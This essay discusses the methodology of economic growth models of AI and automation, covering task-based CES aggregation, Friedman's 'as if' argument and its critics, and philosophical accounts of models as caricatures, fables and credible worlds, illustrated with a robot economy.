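So far, every task has been equally important, and machines have been equally productive at each task they can do. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, each task has its own weight, and the productivity of machines and of workers varies by task and can change over time. Firms use machines for a task when the productivity of machines divided by the rental price of capital is at least as high as the productivity of workers divided by the wage.

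Their Proposition 1 states that output still takes the form [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ). The capital term is now

A = Z[∫ ψ(i)^(σ−1) di]^(1/(σ−1))

where the integral covers the tasks that machines perform. ψ(i) is the productivity of machines at task i, adjusted for the task's weight, and Z stands for improvements that affect all production equally. B is the same expression for the tasks that workers perform. (Jones and Tonetti use the letters the other way round.) If Z and all the productivities equal 1, the formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

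The tasks that machines do badly count most in this average. With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks automated, A starts at 4. If machines become four times as productive at every automated task, A rises to 16. A also rises to 16 if they become infinitely productive at half the automated tasks and no better at the rest.

Jones and Tonetti calculated both terms for the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. The labor-augmenting term grew by 2.3 percent a year and the capital-augmenting term fell by 1.0 percent a year. Automation should move the terms in these directions, but the evidence is weak because the calculation assumes the CES form and competitive markets. Also, when income shares are stable, a fall in the capital term means little more than that capital grew faster than output. In the computer industry, the capital term instead grew by 9.5 percent a year, which the model can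 attribute to machines improving fast enough to outweigh the effect of automation spreading them over more tasks.

The proposition has changed less than the estimates that depend on it. Jones and Tonetti already stated it in their January 2026 draft, where they estimated that machine productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. They lowered this minimum to three points in the March draft.

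### The elasticity between capital and labor

The σ in this aggregate function is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor only while the set of automated tasks stays the same. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks that machines already do, and also automate tasks that workers used to do.

Suppose an economy spends as much on machines as on workers, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to labor. With a fixed set of automated tasks, firms would use about 5 percent more capital per worker. If they also automate tasks that occupied 2 percent of the workforce, they need about 2 percent more capital and 2 percent less labor, so capital per worker rises by about 9 percent in all. The elasticity between capital and labor is then about 0.9, although σ is still 0.5. Jones and Tonetti therefore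 treat estimates of the capital-labor elasticity as upper limits for σ and set σ at 0.3. The economy in which machines can do 90 percent of the tasks is an extreme case, since its capital-labor elasticity is infinite when it has three units of capital.

This also limits the sense in which the aggregate function is CES. Jones and Tonetti write that A and B do not depend on K and L, but that can be true only if wages and rental prices are held fixed. In the economy as a whole, extra capital lowers its rental price relative to wages, so machines take over more tasks, and A and B change. Their formulas for the income shares still hold, because machines and workers cost the same for tasks at the threshold of automation. But a forecaster who increased K greatly while holding A, B and σ fixed would understate how far machines replace workers.

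### Firms that cannot substitute at all

Task models allow every firm to reassign its machines and workers. Much earlier, Houthakker (1955), in *The Pareto Distribution and the Cobb-Douglas Production Function in Activity Analysis*, derived an aggregate production function without this flexibility. He considered production units, such as workshops, that each need fixed amounts of two inputs per unit of output. Each has limited capacity and operates only if the price of its product covers the cost of its inputs. When wages fall, workshops that need a lot of labor become profitable and open. The industry as a whole then uses more labor relative to the other input, even though no workshop has changed its method.

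Houthakker showed that if the workshops' efficiency follows a Pareto distribution, total output is exactly a Cobb-Douglas function of the total inputs. Let a₁ and a₂ be a workshop's requirements for the two inputs, and suppose that the capacity available at each combination is proportional to a₁^(α₁−1) · a₂^(α₂−1), so that very efficient workshops are rare. The exponents of the aggregate function are then α₁/(α₁ + α₂ + 1) and α₂/(α₁ + α₂ + 1). If α₁ is 2 and α₂ is 1, they are one half and one quarter. The remaining quarter of revenue is profit for the owners of the more efficient workshops. An economist who fitted this function to data would learn how efficiency varies among workshops, but not how easily any of them can replace labor.

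David Levhari extended the method to CES functions in 1968, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* applies it to AI. In this model, a firm's work is a sequence of necessary steps. The firm can give AI a run of consecutive steps, called a "chain", and have a worker check only the final result. For example, three steps might take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes. If the firm considers each step separately, its best plan is to have a person do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time including checks. If AI attempts all three at once, it succeeds only about one time in four, but each attempt takes only four minutes of human time, to check the last step. The expected total is therefore 15.6 minutes. So the firm should give AI the middle step, even though that step considered alone would take less human time if a person did it. This contradicts the rule in Jones and Tonetti's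 model, where firms assign each task by its own costs.

Once a firm has organized its work, it needs manual labor and "AI management labor", the labor of checking AI's output, in fixed proportions. All firms organize themselves the same way and only then find out how effectively they can use AI. Suppose each unit of output sells for 1 and takes one hour of manual labor at a wage of 0.4. It also takes 1/e hours of AI management at a wage of 0.3, where e is the firm's effectiveness. A firm with an effectiveness of 0.5 just breaks even, and less effective firms shut down. If the wage for AI management falls to 0.24, the break-even effectiveness falls to 0.4. The firms that now open need between 2 and 2.5 hours of AI management per unit, more than any firm that was already operating, so the economy's mix of inputs shifts toward AI management.

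The mix shifts exactly as a CES function requires if effectiveness has the right distribution across firms. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* assumes the aggregate CES function and solves for the distribution that would produce it, which is possible for any σ below 1. Because every firm uses the same manual labor per unit of output and the capital stock is fixed, changes in wages move the economy along a single line of input combinations. The CES formula holds on that line but has no established meaning away from it. For a true CES function of all three inputs, firms would have to differ in at least two of their input requirements, as Houthakker's workshops do.

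### How much the derivations prove

Each of these derivations replaces an assumption about the whole economy with an assumption about its parts, and none starts from measured production. The task models assume a CES function in their first equation, with the same elasticity of substitution between every pair of tasks at any quantity, so it is not surprising that they also derive one. Nobody has measured substitution between tasks closely enough to justify that equation. Houthakker and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* assume a particular distribution of firms instead of a CES function.

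Very different accounts of how firms work lead to the same small family of functions, so an economist can use the CES form without committing to any one account. But they cannot tell from aggregate data which account is true. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* acknowledges this about its own model, in which total inputs and output do not show how firms arrange their steps.

Trammell and Korinek describe a more troubling version of the problem. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an economist estimates that B is 4. The labor term in the formula is then 1/(4L). The same data fit a function in which labor has a weight of 2 and a productivity of 8, because 2/(8L) equals 1/(4L). While σ stays at 0.5, nobody could tell the two functions apart. But if AI made capital and labor perfect substitutes, the wage would be 4 under the first function and 16 under the second.

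The task models also hold the list of tasks fixed. When tasks are complements, a new task can hold production back, so adding one could easily lower output. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with oxen and now with satellite-guided tractors. This works well for farming, but it is harder to identify an old task that web developers now do in a new way.

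The task models do not solve the problem of adding up different capital goods either. Jones and Tonetti let machines be good at some tasks and bad at others, but their capital stock is still a sum of identical units that firms can assign to any task. In the example with three units of capital, a third of the stock moved to new tasks at no cost, but a firm cannot reassign a welding robot to reviewing contracts. The assumption is more reasonable for the computers that run AI, since the same chips can review contracts or write software, but those computers are only a small part of any country's capital.

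## "As if" assumptions and the test of prediction

A task model assumes that firms can move capital from welding to contract review at no cost. Firms can't do this, but many economists would reply that it doesn't matter if the model predicts well. The classic statement of that reply is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. A Cambridge collection with the same title introduces the essay as the most cited and most controversial work on economic method of the twentieth century.

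### Friedman's argument

Friedman was answering critics who complained that businesspeople do not calculate marginal costs and that real markets are not perfectly competitive.

1. The purpose of economic theory is to make correct predictions about things that nobody has observed yet.
2. No theory has fully realistic assumptions, because every theory leaves almost everything out. A complete theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of the traders' eyes.
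3. Nobody can tell which omissions matter just by looking at them. The only way to find out is to compare the theory's predictions with what happens.
4. So asking whether the assumptions are realistic enough is the same as asking whether the predictions are accurate enough, for the phenomena that the theory is meant to explain.
5. Critics who show only that an assumption is false have therefore not damaged the theory. They need another theory that predicts better.

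Friedman's first example comes from physics. In a vacuum, a body falls 16t² feet in t seconds. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if it were in a vacuum, although the air around it has a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. A feather does not, and neither does a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet. The formula predicts that this ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and reach 800 feet per second, but air resistance makes it noticeably slower. The air is thinner at that height, so someone who considered only how close the air was to a vacuum would have expected the formula to work better there. Friedman concluded that a hypothesis must include a statement of the circumstances in which its formula works, and that scientists revise this statement as they gain experience.

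Friedman then turned to leaves, which are usually denser on the south side of a tree. An observer can predict this by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as its neighbors allow, and can also correctly predict that the difference will shrink or disappear on the northern slope of a hill. Expert billiard players make their shots as if they could solve the equations of motion in their heads. Friedman thought that firms likewise behave as if they knew all their costs and maximized their expected profits.

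In each of these cases, something explains why the false description works. Leaves grow where there is sunlight, players who miss too often do not become experts, and firms that stray far from maximum profit lose money and close. The aggregate production function has no comparable support, because nothing drives out economies whose machines cannot be added up into a single quantity of capital, K. Schefold's argument that industries buy broad and haphazard mixes of inputs comes closest to an explanation, but it covers only modest changes.

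Scholars still disagree about what Friedman meant. *'The methodology of positive economics' (1953) does not give us the methodology* (2003) describes the essay as a mix of inconsistent ideas that readers can use to build several different positions. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that most readers have misunderstood the essay because they overlooked its use of ideal types, which are deliberately simplified concepts such as perfect competition. The version in the five steps above matters most for growth models because, if it is correct, the aggregation problem is irrelevant to the models' value.

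### Solow's more modest position

Solow also accepted false assumptions, but on stricter terms. In 1956 he wrote that a theory's crucial assumptions must be reasonably realistic, and that a result is suspect if it seems to come from a dubious one. *The Artifact and the Experimental Report*, a historical study, notes that the remark may sound casual but set up Solow's dismissal of the prevailing approach. A follower of Friedman would have had to wait for Harrod and Domar's model to make bad predictions, but Solow could object to it immediately because changing one assumption had made its result disappear.

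Solow was also less committed to the aggregate production function than his reputation suggests. When he used one in 1957 to measure American technical progress, he wrote that taking it seriously required "something more than the usual 'willing suspension of disbelief'". He defended it as only a little less legitimate than the aggregate consumption function, which relates a country's total spending to its total income. According to Felipe and McCombie, Felipe and Fisher replied in 2003 that the conditions for adding up production are much stricter than those for adding up consumption.

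In 1966, Solow said that he had never thought of the production function as "a rigorous justifiable concept" and called it either a parable or a device for handling data. As a device, it should be used only as long as it gave good empirical results, and given up if it stopped doing so. This is close to Friedman's test. But a parable does not have to fit data, so it is more natural to judge it by Solow's 1956 test, which is whether its lesson depends on a dubious assumption.

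Economists who study transformative AI can use the function only as a parable, since there are no data yet from an economy transformed by AI. Many nevertheless take σ from estimates based on today's economy. That is a reasonable starting point, but a good fit to present data doesn't show that the model will hold when machines can do every job.

### Samuelson, Simon and Hausman

Samuelson attacked Friedman's argument at a symposium of the American Economic Association, and his name for it, the "F-twist", stuck. He defined it as the view that a theory is sound if some of its consequences are accurate enough, however unrealistic its assumptions. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) reconstructs his objection. If A is a theory's assumptions and C is everything that follows from them, then C includes A, because A follows from itself. So C cannot be entirely true if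 A is partly false. Economists usually check only a small part of C. If that part is true, it supports at most the part of the theory needed to derive it.

This is a good argument against step 4, which lets economists ignore everything outside a theory's intended field. For example, the long stability of capital's share of income is some evidence that tasks are complements, as task models assume, but it is no evidence about what happens to wages once machines can do all the tasks.

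If Samuelson's objection meant that every assumption must be true, it would rule out every usable model. His own surrogate production function, published the year before the symposium papers, was an "as if" construction. But he tried to prove that it would work, and he later admitted that the proof covered only a special case. Stanley Wong argued in 1973 that a good theory should also answer the question "why?", and that neither Friedman nor Samuelson left room for explanation.

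Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions, noticed a different weakness. Simon argued that nobody had checked whether firms produce the most profitable quantities, because an outside observer would be no better than the firm at finding the optimum. But there was plenty of evidence about how managers decide, and it showed that they do not make the necessary calculations. Friedman had written as though economists could check what firms produce against the optimum but could not check how managers decide.

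Simon instead proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation", which says that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately right. This is why a physicist may ignore the air around a compact ball. This principle is hard to use in defense of growth models, since Fisher saw no sensible reason to think that economies come close to the aggregation conditions. However, a conclusion can also be true when the assumptions are far from true. For example, Brown found that a higher profit rate means a lower wage in economies that have no aggregate production function.

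In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts, for the sake of argument, that economists should care only about predictions in a limited field, and shows that Friedman's conclusion still does not follow. He compares judging a theory to judging a used car. A good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a test drive shows only a small sample of how it will perform, so it is also useful to have a mechanic look under the hood. The mechanic's opinion matters most when the car has broken down or when the owner wants to drive it in new conditions.

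Hausman grants that some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that a car needs less inspection after seven years of trouble-free driving. But he points out that economic data are harder to interpret than a test drive, so inspection matters more for theories than for cars.

One of Friedman's own examples supports Hausman. Friedman was willing to treat cigarette companies as perfect competitors when predicting the effect of a cigarette tax on retail prices, but he admitted that the same assumption would have failed under price controls in the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the controls held prices down, so perfect competitors would have produced less. The companies produced more, presumably because each wanted to protect its brand and market share. Friedman added that economists would "doubtless" have recognized the problem in advance. They could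 have done so only by examining the assumption and considering how cigarette companies differ from perfect competitors, because there was not yet a failed prediction to learn from.

### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

The philosopher Alan Musgrave, in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981), blamed the F-twist on Friedman's failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. His distinction offers a way to decide which false assumptions deserve attention.

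- A *negligibility assumption* states that some factor has hardly any effect on the thing under study, as air resistance has hardly any effect on a ball dropped from a roof.
- A *domain assumption* states where a theory applies. A theory of an economy without foreign trade does not apply to the Netherlands.
- A *heuristic assumption* makes a theory easier to develop. An astronomer might first calculate a planet's orbit as if there were no other planets, and then add the others.

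The consequences of an unrealistic assumption depend on its type. "There is no air" is false, but the prediction requires only that the air make no noticeable difference, which may be true. If no real economy satisfies a domain assumption, the theory applies to nothing. A false heuristic assumption does no harm if someone later removes it and the conclusion still holds.

Musgrave's scheme helps to sort four common assumptions of AI growth models, although the right category depends on the question.

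When economists write K for all capital, they are in effect claiming that the differences among machines are negligible. This is plausible if the question is whether output can grow without more workers, because that depends on whether the economy can manufacture everything production needs. It is much less plausible for wages. Felipe and McCombie report that in the firm-level data Wilson used to test for a single capital stock, software was especially labor-saving, while trucks and general-purpose machinery made labor more useful. A billion dollars of software and a billion dollars of trucks could therefore push wages in opposite directions, but a model with a single K would treat them as the same.

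Perfect competition is a domain assumption in models of the labor share, meaning that their results apply where firms compete for workers and customers. If firms use market power to charge 25 percent more than their costs, a labor share that would have been 67 percent falls to 54 percent, even if no machine has replaced anyone. The results would therefore need correction if a few companies controlled the best AI systems and charged well above cost. Competition matters less for whether output can keep growing without more workers, since monopoly profits can also pay for new machines.

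A constant elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is mostly a heuristic assumption that keeps the algebra short. Jones and Tonetti have already partly removed it, since σ in their model changes as firms automate more tasks. For small changes in inputs, a constant σ is also a safe negligibility assumption. Neither defense covers a forecast of output with a hundred times as much capital, because the forecast depends directly on σ staying the same as capital grows.

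The fixed set of tasks is probably a harmless simplification over a few years, but over several decades it becomes a domain assumption, and a crucial one in Solow's sense. Suppose that each year machines learn to do 5 percent of the tasks that still need people, while the total number of tasks grows by 1 percent and only people can do the new ones at first. The automated share then levels off at 83 percent. Results about full automation apply only if machines can also take over new tasks about as quickly as people invent them. Whether AI will be able to do that is one of the main points of disagreement.

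### Replies for an instrumentalist

*Instrumentalists* hold that theories are tools for prediction and that nothing else about them matters. They can object that examining a model's assumptions reveals too much, since every model has false ones. The aggregation theorems, for example, prove that K does not exist but do not show how large the resulting errors are. This is a fair complaint about critics who stop at the theorems. Step 3 still fails, though, because economists can also learn which omissions matter without comparing predictions with events. They can add the missing factor to the model and see whether the answer changes. This tells them only about models, but they can do it before any data exist.

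Another reply is that critics have no better theory. Charles Ferguson took this line in 1969. He accepted that the Cambridge criticisms of capital were valid but considered their importance an empirical matter. Until econometricians settled it, he wrote, relying on the theory was "a matter of faith", and "I personally have faith". Felipe and McCombie call this a poor argument, and it is even weaker for AI, because a simple rule that output per person in the United States grows by 2 percent a year would have been hard to beat for more than a century. On a strict test of prediction, economists should prefer that rule, even though it ignores AI entirely. The best reason to doubt it is that machines might become able to do nearly all the work, which is an argument about assumptions.

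Instrumentalists have a stronger case when they accept more kinds of evidence as tests of a model. For Friedman, a prediction could concern past events that the person making it did not know about, so economists can test a model of automation on the mechanization of farming. He also thought a model's success with one kind of phenomenon could raise confidence in its predictions about another, depending on how closely the two are related. He allowed indirect tests of assumptions as well, so economists could check, for instance, whether firms hand over tasks to AI when it becomes cheaper than workers.

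These are sensible ways to use the evidence, but they lose most of the original argument's appeal because someone has to judge how closely farm machinery resembles AI that can do every task, and past predictions cannot settle that. The most important difference may be that tractors left plenty of other work for people to do. Friedman conceded that when no satisfactory test is possible in the near future, economists have to rely on judgment and on "the inadequate evidence available".

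### Predicting an economy that nobody has observed

For transformative AI, the available data are like the ball dropped from the roof, while the forecasts concern the ball dropped from the airplane. In the earlier CES economy, output starts at 1 and capital grows a hundredfold while labor stays fixed. The table compares those results with the effect of a 10 percent increase in capital.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10% more capital | Output with 100 times as much capital |
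|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.049 | 30.25 |

After a 10 percent increase in capital, the three predictions differ by less than 0.2 percent, too little for national statistics to detect reliably. After a hundredfold increase, the largest prediction is 15 times the smallest. Income shares distinguish the three cases better, since labor's share after the 10 percent increase would be about 52, 50 or 49 percent. But market power and new technology also affect income shares, and large-scale automation might change σ itself.

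Economists can avoid most of these numbers by predicting only directions, such as a fall in the labor share. D. Wade Hands, who studies economic method, points out that such predictions are much easier to get right, so getting them right is weak evidence. A fall in the labor share would fit a model of automation, but also one of growing monopoly power. This is awkward for anyone who trusts simple models to predict directions but not sizes, because the predictions they trust most are also the hardest to test severely.

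Even a model with an excellent record of prediction might not predict well under transformative AI. In 1971 Fisher simulated economies in which no aggregate production function existed and fitted Cobb-Douglas functions to their totals. As Felipe and McCombie describe, the functions gave good results as long as labor's share was roughly constant, even when other variables moved a great deal. Fisher concluded that the constant share made the function work, not the other way round. A stable labor share is one of the two patterns that AI would have to break to count as transformative.

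## Fables, caricatures and credible worlds

Economists cannot yet point to successful predictions about an economy transformed by AI, so they need another reason to trust their models. Philosophers and economists have offered four accounts of how people can learn something true from a model with false assumptions, comparing models to caricatures, fables, credible imaginary worlds, and the books in a library. Economists can conclude more from a model under some of these accounts than under others, and a very simple model of automation shows where the accounts differ.

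### An economy where robots build robots

Suppose robots can do every job, including building more robots. Yearly output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of robots, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the yearly output of one robot and one worker. People can consume the output or turn it into new robots. The table assumes 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and robots that each produce half a unit.

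| Robots | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 20,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

If people save enough to build robots faster than robots wear out, output grows forever, even without more workers or better technology. The wage never changes, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Today's robots cannot do every job, let alone reproduce themselves without human help.

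### Caricatures

*Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian 1978) describes a model as a story with an exact structure, used to answer questions of the form "What would happen if such and such were the case?" Economists who apply a model as an *approximation* suppose that its conclusions are nearly right because its assumptions are nearly right. Those who apply it as a *caricature* exaggerate one feature of the economy to see its effect.

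One of their examples is Michael Spence's model of education. Employers may pay graduates more partly because college attracts people who would have been good at the job anyway. To study this, Spence assumed that education has no effect on how productive workers are. He did not think this was true, or even the best simple approximation, but a more accurate model would have made the effect he was studying harder to see. Similarly, Samuelson studied pensions by assuming that everyone lives for two periods, working in one and retired in the other.

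Gibbard and Varian trust a caricature's conclusion only if it still holds when economists exaggerate in other ways. For example, the standard theory of the firm exaggerates how well managers maximize profits, but models with clumsy managers give similar results in the long run if unprofitable firms close.

The robot model exaggerates how well machines replace workers. If other caricatures give the same result, an economist may conclude that better substitutes for labor *tend* to make growth depend less on the number of workers and to lower labor's share of income. Other forces could outweigh this tendency, and the model gives no usable growth rate. Unlike Friedman, Gibbard and Varian argue that economists can extrapolate to new situations only if accurate assumptions have some connection with accurate conclusions.

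Whether perfect substitution is a good approximation depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose machines can do 99 percent of the tasks, rather than all of them, in the earlier task model with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. As machines are added, output levels off as it approaches 10,000 times what the workers could produce unaided. An economist could therefore safely ignore the remaining 1 percent of tasks for a long time, though not indefinitely.

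The philosopher Russell Dancy, who commented on Gibbard and Varian in the same journal issue, thought they had missed the critics' point. He took the critics to be objecting that the standard economic models were "not selective but fictional", rather than that they were rough. This objection has some force against the robot model. Machines already replace some workers, so the model exaggerates something real, but no factory reproduces itself without people, so that part of the model is invented.

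### Fables

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein would not object to an invented model. His *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006) compares models to fables. Fables leave out most of real life so that readers can see one thing clearly, and nobody tests their morals against data.

His own example is a model of a jungle, which he built with Michele Piccione. It resembles the textbook model of a market, except that nobody owns anything and the strong can take what they want from the weak. They proved that this economy has an equilibrium, which under some technical conditions is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Textbooks prove the same about competitive markets. The jungle model predicts nothing, but a student who has seen it will be slower to admire markets just because they are efficient.

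Rubinstein also shows how sensible assumptions can produce absurd conclusions. Adam, in the Garden of Eden, is so impatient that he would always give up two apples tomorrow to get one more today. A long chain of such trades implies that he would give up an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting in 18 days, for a single apple now. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurdity in circumstances far from those it was devised for. He thinks economists can keep the model but should expect it to fail there. An economy with a hundred times as many machines is far from the circumstances for which economists devised production functions.

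In *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists* (2017), Rubinstein writes that a story can at best show that an outcome is possible or that some element may be critical to it. He would test a model's assumptions rather than its predictions, much as a reader asks whether the opening of a story is plausible. He restates this position in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026), saying that models, like stories, can be interesting or dull, realistic or unrealistic, but not right or wrong. The article includes a parody in which an employer has 17 excuses to cut his governess's pay, each by one ruble. Losing the job would cost her 8.5 rubles, so he calculates that she will accept exactly eight cuts, but she refuses the first and leaves.

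Read as a fable, the robot model teaches that if an economy can manufacture its own workers, nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the machines. That is a good reason to ask who will own them. But Rubinstein's view rules out using the model to set policy or to forecast a growth rate, or even a falling labor share. He has worked on bargaining theory for much of his career, yet he turns down requests for advice on negotiations because he thinks the theory has nothing to contribute.

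This is the most cautious of the four accounts, but fables can also mislead. In 2004 Rubinstein asked Israeli students how many of a company's 196 workers it should keep during a recession. Keeping 100 would maximize profits, though the company would still make money if it kept everyone. When students saw the profits in a table, the share who chose 100 ranged from 13 percent in philosophy to 49 percent in one of two economics departments. In four of the six groups, he gave some students a formula for profits instead, and about 75 percent of them chose 100. These groups included mathematics, where only 16 percent of those who saw the table chose 100. The formula apparently made students pay less attention to the workers. Someone reading Y = AK + BL may also notice the rising output and overlook that none of the gain goes to workers.

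### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden wants models to offer more than the moral of a fable. His *Credible Worlds* (2000) examines two famous models that seem to explain real events even though their assumptions are plainly false.

The first is George Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth $1,000 to owners and $1,500 to buyers, and they could trade.

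The other is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling scatters dimes and pennies over its 64 squares, leaving some empty. Each coin represents a household that is content if at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. He moves each discontented household to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and repeats this until no household is discontented. The dimes and pennies usually end up sharply segregated, although every household would have accepted a mixed neighborhood. Sugden ran the model on a computer and got the same result.

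Akerlof and Schelling proved things only about an imaginary market and an imaginary city. Sugden thinks readers apply these results to real markets and cities by *induction*, reasoning from known cases to new ones. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and Philadelphia will expect it in Cleveland. For Sugden, Schelling's checkerboard is one more city to generalize from, and he asks whether Cleveland's geography is really more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's. The philosopher Mäki replies that the checkerboard also isolates the effect of household preferences, because its assumptions remove other causes of segregation, such as zoning and differences in income.

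Sugden considers the inference stronger when the imaginary world is credible, meaning that its assumptions fit together and agree with what people know about causes in the real world. Arbitrary details don't make it less credible, just as a novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can call him Frank and have him live in Ipswich.

If F is a possible cause and R is its effect in the model, Sugden distinguishes three inferences about the real world:

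- *Explanation*: F and R both occur, so F probably causes R.
- *Prediction*: F occurs, so R probably will too.
- *Abduction*: R occurs, so F is probably at work.

In the robot model, F is machines that can do every job, and R is growth without more workers and a labor share close to zero. Neither exists yet, so there is nothing to explain. Abduction from the smaller falls in the labor share that have already happened would be reckless, because growing market power could also explain them. That leaves the conditional prediction that if machines become able to do every job, the economy will grow without more workers and the labor share will be close to zero.

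Even this conditional has weaker support than Schelling's conclusion. Sugden trusts a model more when real cases belong to the same category, as Detroit and Baltimore do with Schelling's checkerboard. No real economy runs without workers. The closest case may be the Malthusian age Korinek describes, when population and output grew together until land ran short. Induction from that case suggests that a robot economy would also grow until something else became scarce.

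### Credibility and familiarity

A critic can object that "credible" just means "familiar". Sugden partly concedes this. In a note, he leans toward David Hume's view that induction rests on associations of ideas that people naturally make. He also observes that economists accept standard assumptions, such as utility maximization, without asking for a new justification in each paper. Familiarity is a particularly poor guide to robots. Readers of science fiction can easily imagine a factory that copies itself, but that isn't evidence that one would work, and an economy without workers could be possible even though it seems strange.

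Sugden answers that the assumptions must also agree with evidence. Experiments and data from many markets support Akerlof's assumption that prices adjust until supply equals demand, and psychological research supports Schelling's mild preferences. To make the robot model credible in the same way, economists would need evidence that machines can mine, repair and build with less and less human help. Aydinonat makes a related criticism in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*. He thinks the economist Itzhak Gilboa and his coauthors, who emphasize the similarity between a model and the world, overlook the role of idealizations, and he proposes treating models as arguments. This is useful because readers can then ask which premises a conclusion needs, as well as whether the model seems lifelike.

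### How something could happen and how it does

Schelling sometimes claimed only that his model showed certain mechanisms *could* work. Philosophers call this a *how-possibly explanation*. The model refutes the claim that segregation must come from official policy or strong prejudice, because segregation arises on the checkerboard without either. It does not show what segregated Detroit, which would take evidence about Detroit itself.

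In 2000, Sugden rejected this as a complete account of Schelling and Akerlof because both discussed real cases at such length. Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, still defends credible worlds but accepts that many modelers see their work as exploring concepts. Sugden also regrets having called Akerlof's and Schelling's strategies clearly realist, meaning aimed at describing real causes.

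The robot model is a good how-possibly explanation. It is a counterexample to the claim that growth in output must come from more workers or better technology. But how-possibly explanations are easy to construct, and an opponent can add a fixed supply of land to the model and show that growth could also stop. An outcome that is possible in the algebra may also be impossible in practice if, say, robots cannot get enough energy.

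### Choosing from a library

The economist Dani Rodrik thinks it is normal for models to conflict. He argues in *Economists vs Economics* (2015) that economics progresses by adding models to a library, not by replacing old models with better ones, because people keep changing the social world. He sums this up in *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018) as "a model, not the model". On this view, the economist's skill lies in choosing the model that fits the case.

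Economists choose among models by checking each one's *critical* assumptions, which are essentially the ones Solow called crucial. A Cato Institute review of Rodrik's book *Economics Rules* describes his example of the minimum wage. A minimum wage above the market wage reduces employment if employers have to take the market wage as given, but it may increase employment if they can influence wages. Suppose a firm employs ten people at $10 an hour and would have to pay everyone $11 to attract an eleventh. Hiring that person would raise its hourly wage bill by $21, from $100 to $121, so it will not hire someone who adds $15 of output. With a minimum wage of $11, it must pay the first ten people $11 anyway, so the eleventh costs only $11 more and the firm hires them.

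The robot model's critical assumption is that machines can do every job in production, including making more machines. This is false today, so Rodrik's method favors models with weak links. But economists should keep the robot model, because a model that works badly now may work well later. Rodrik gives the example of models that assume rational, forward-looking people and smoothly working markets. They may have done reasonably well in the 1990s but were largely irrelevant after the 2008 financial crisis, when older Keynesian models became useful again.

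This advice is harder to follow for an economy that does not exist yet, because there is no case to inspect. Economists can only watch whether the critical assumption is becoming more realistic. Rodrik also concedes to the philosophers Till Grüne-Yanoff and Caterina Marchionni that checking assumptions may not rule out enough models. Sometimes a single model is not enough. He thinks explaining the rise in American inequality takes separate models of trade, technology and institutions.

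Rodrik thinks that even when economists cannot agree on a model, they can benefit from agreeing on what they disagree about. Two economists with very different expectations about AI may find that they differ only over whether some necessary task will always need a person. They would then know what evidence to look for, though the question would remain unsettled. Rubinstein, who reviewed Rodrik's book warmly, doubts that any of this makes economics a science, since a library of good fiction also expands people's understanding.

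### Scaffolding

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a problem with applying a model's conclusion to the real world. Economists have few general laws to reason from, so they add many specific assumptions just to get a result. If the result depends on those assumptions, there is little reason to expect it where they don't hold.

In *The Limits of Exact Science*, Cartwright (1999) uses as an example a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides in which people lose skills while unemployed. This makes hiring less profitable, so firms create fewer jobs and unemployment persists. To derive this, Pissarides assumes that there are two overlapping generations, that each is in the job market for exactly two periods, that every job ends when a period does, and that a fixed bargaining rule sets wages. These assumptions make the number of jobs depend on workers' chances of being hired in both the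 current period and the previous one. The idea is plausible, but the proof covers only a very strange labor market, and Cartwright points out how finely tuned its details have to be.

Cartwright once interpreted models as fables too, but in *Models* (2010) she finds them more like parables. A fable usually states its moral, while most parables need an interpretation from outside. In one parable, a vineyard owner pays the same penny to laborers who worked all day and to those who arrived near the end. The events don't show whether the lesson concerns wages, generosity or salvation. Similarly, the robot model doesn't show whether its lesson is about robots, capital in general, or any input that can reproduce itself.

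Even the simple robot model has some scaffolding, the assumption that production needs no land or other fixed resource. If land is necessary and landowners always receive a tenth of income, the wage falls by 16 percent when the number of robots rises from 200 to 2,000, instead of staying the same. Growth from adding robots also eventually stops. Labor's share still falls sharply, from 45 to 8 percent. The constant wage and endless growth therefore depended on leaving out land, but the fall in labor's share did not, at least in this comparison.

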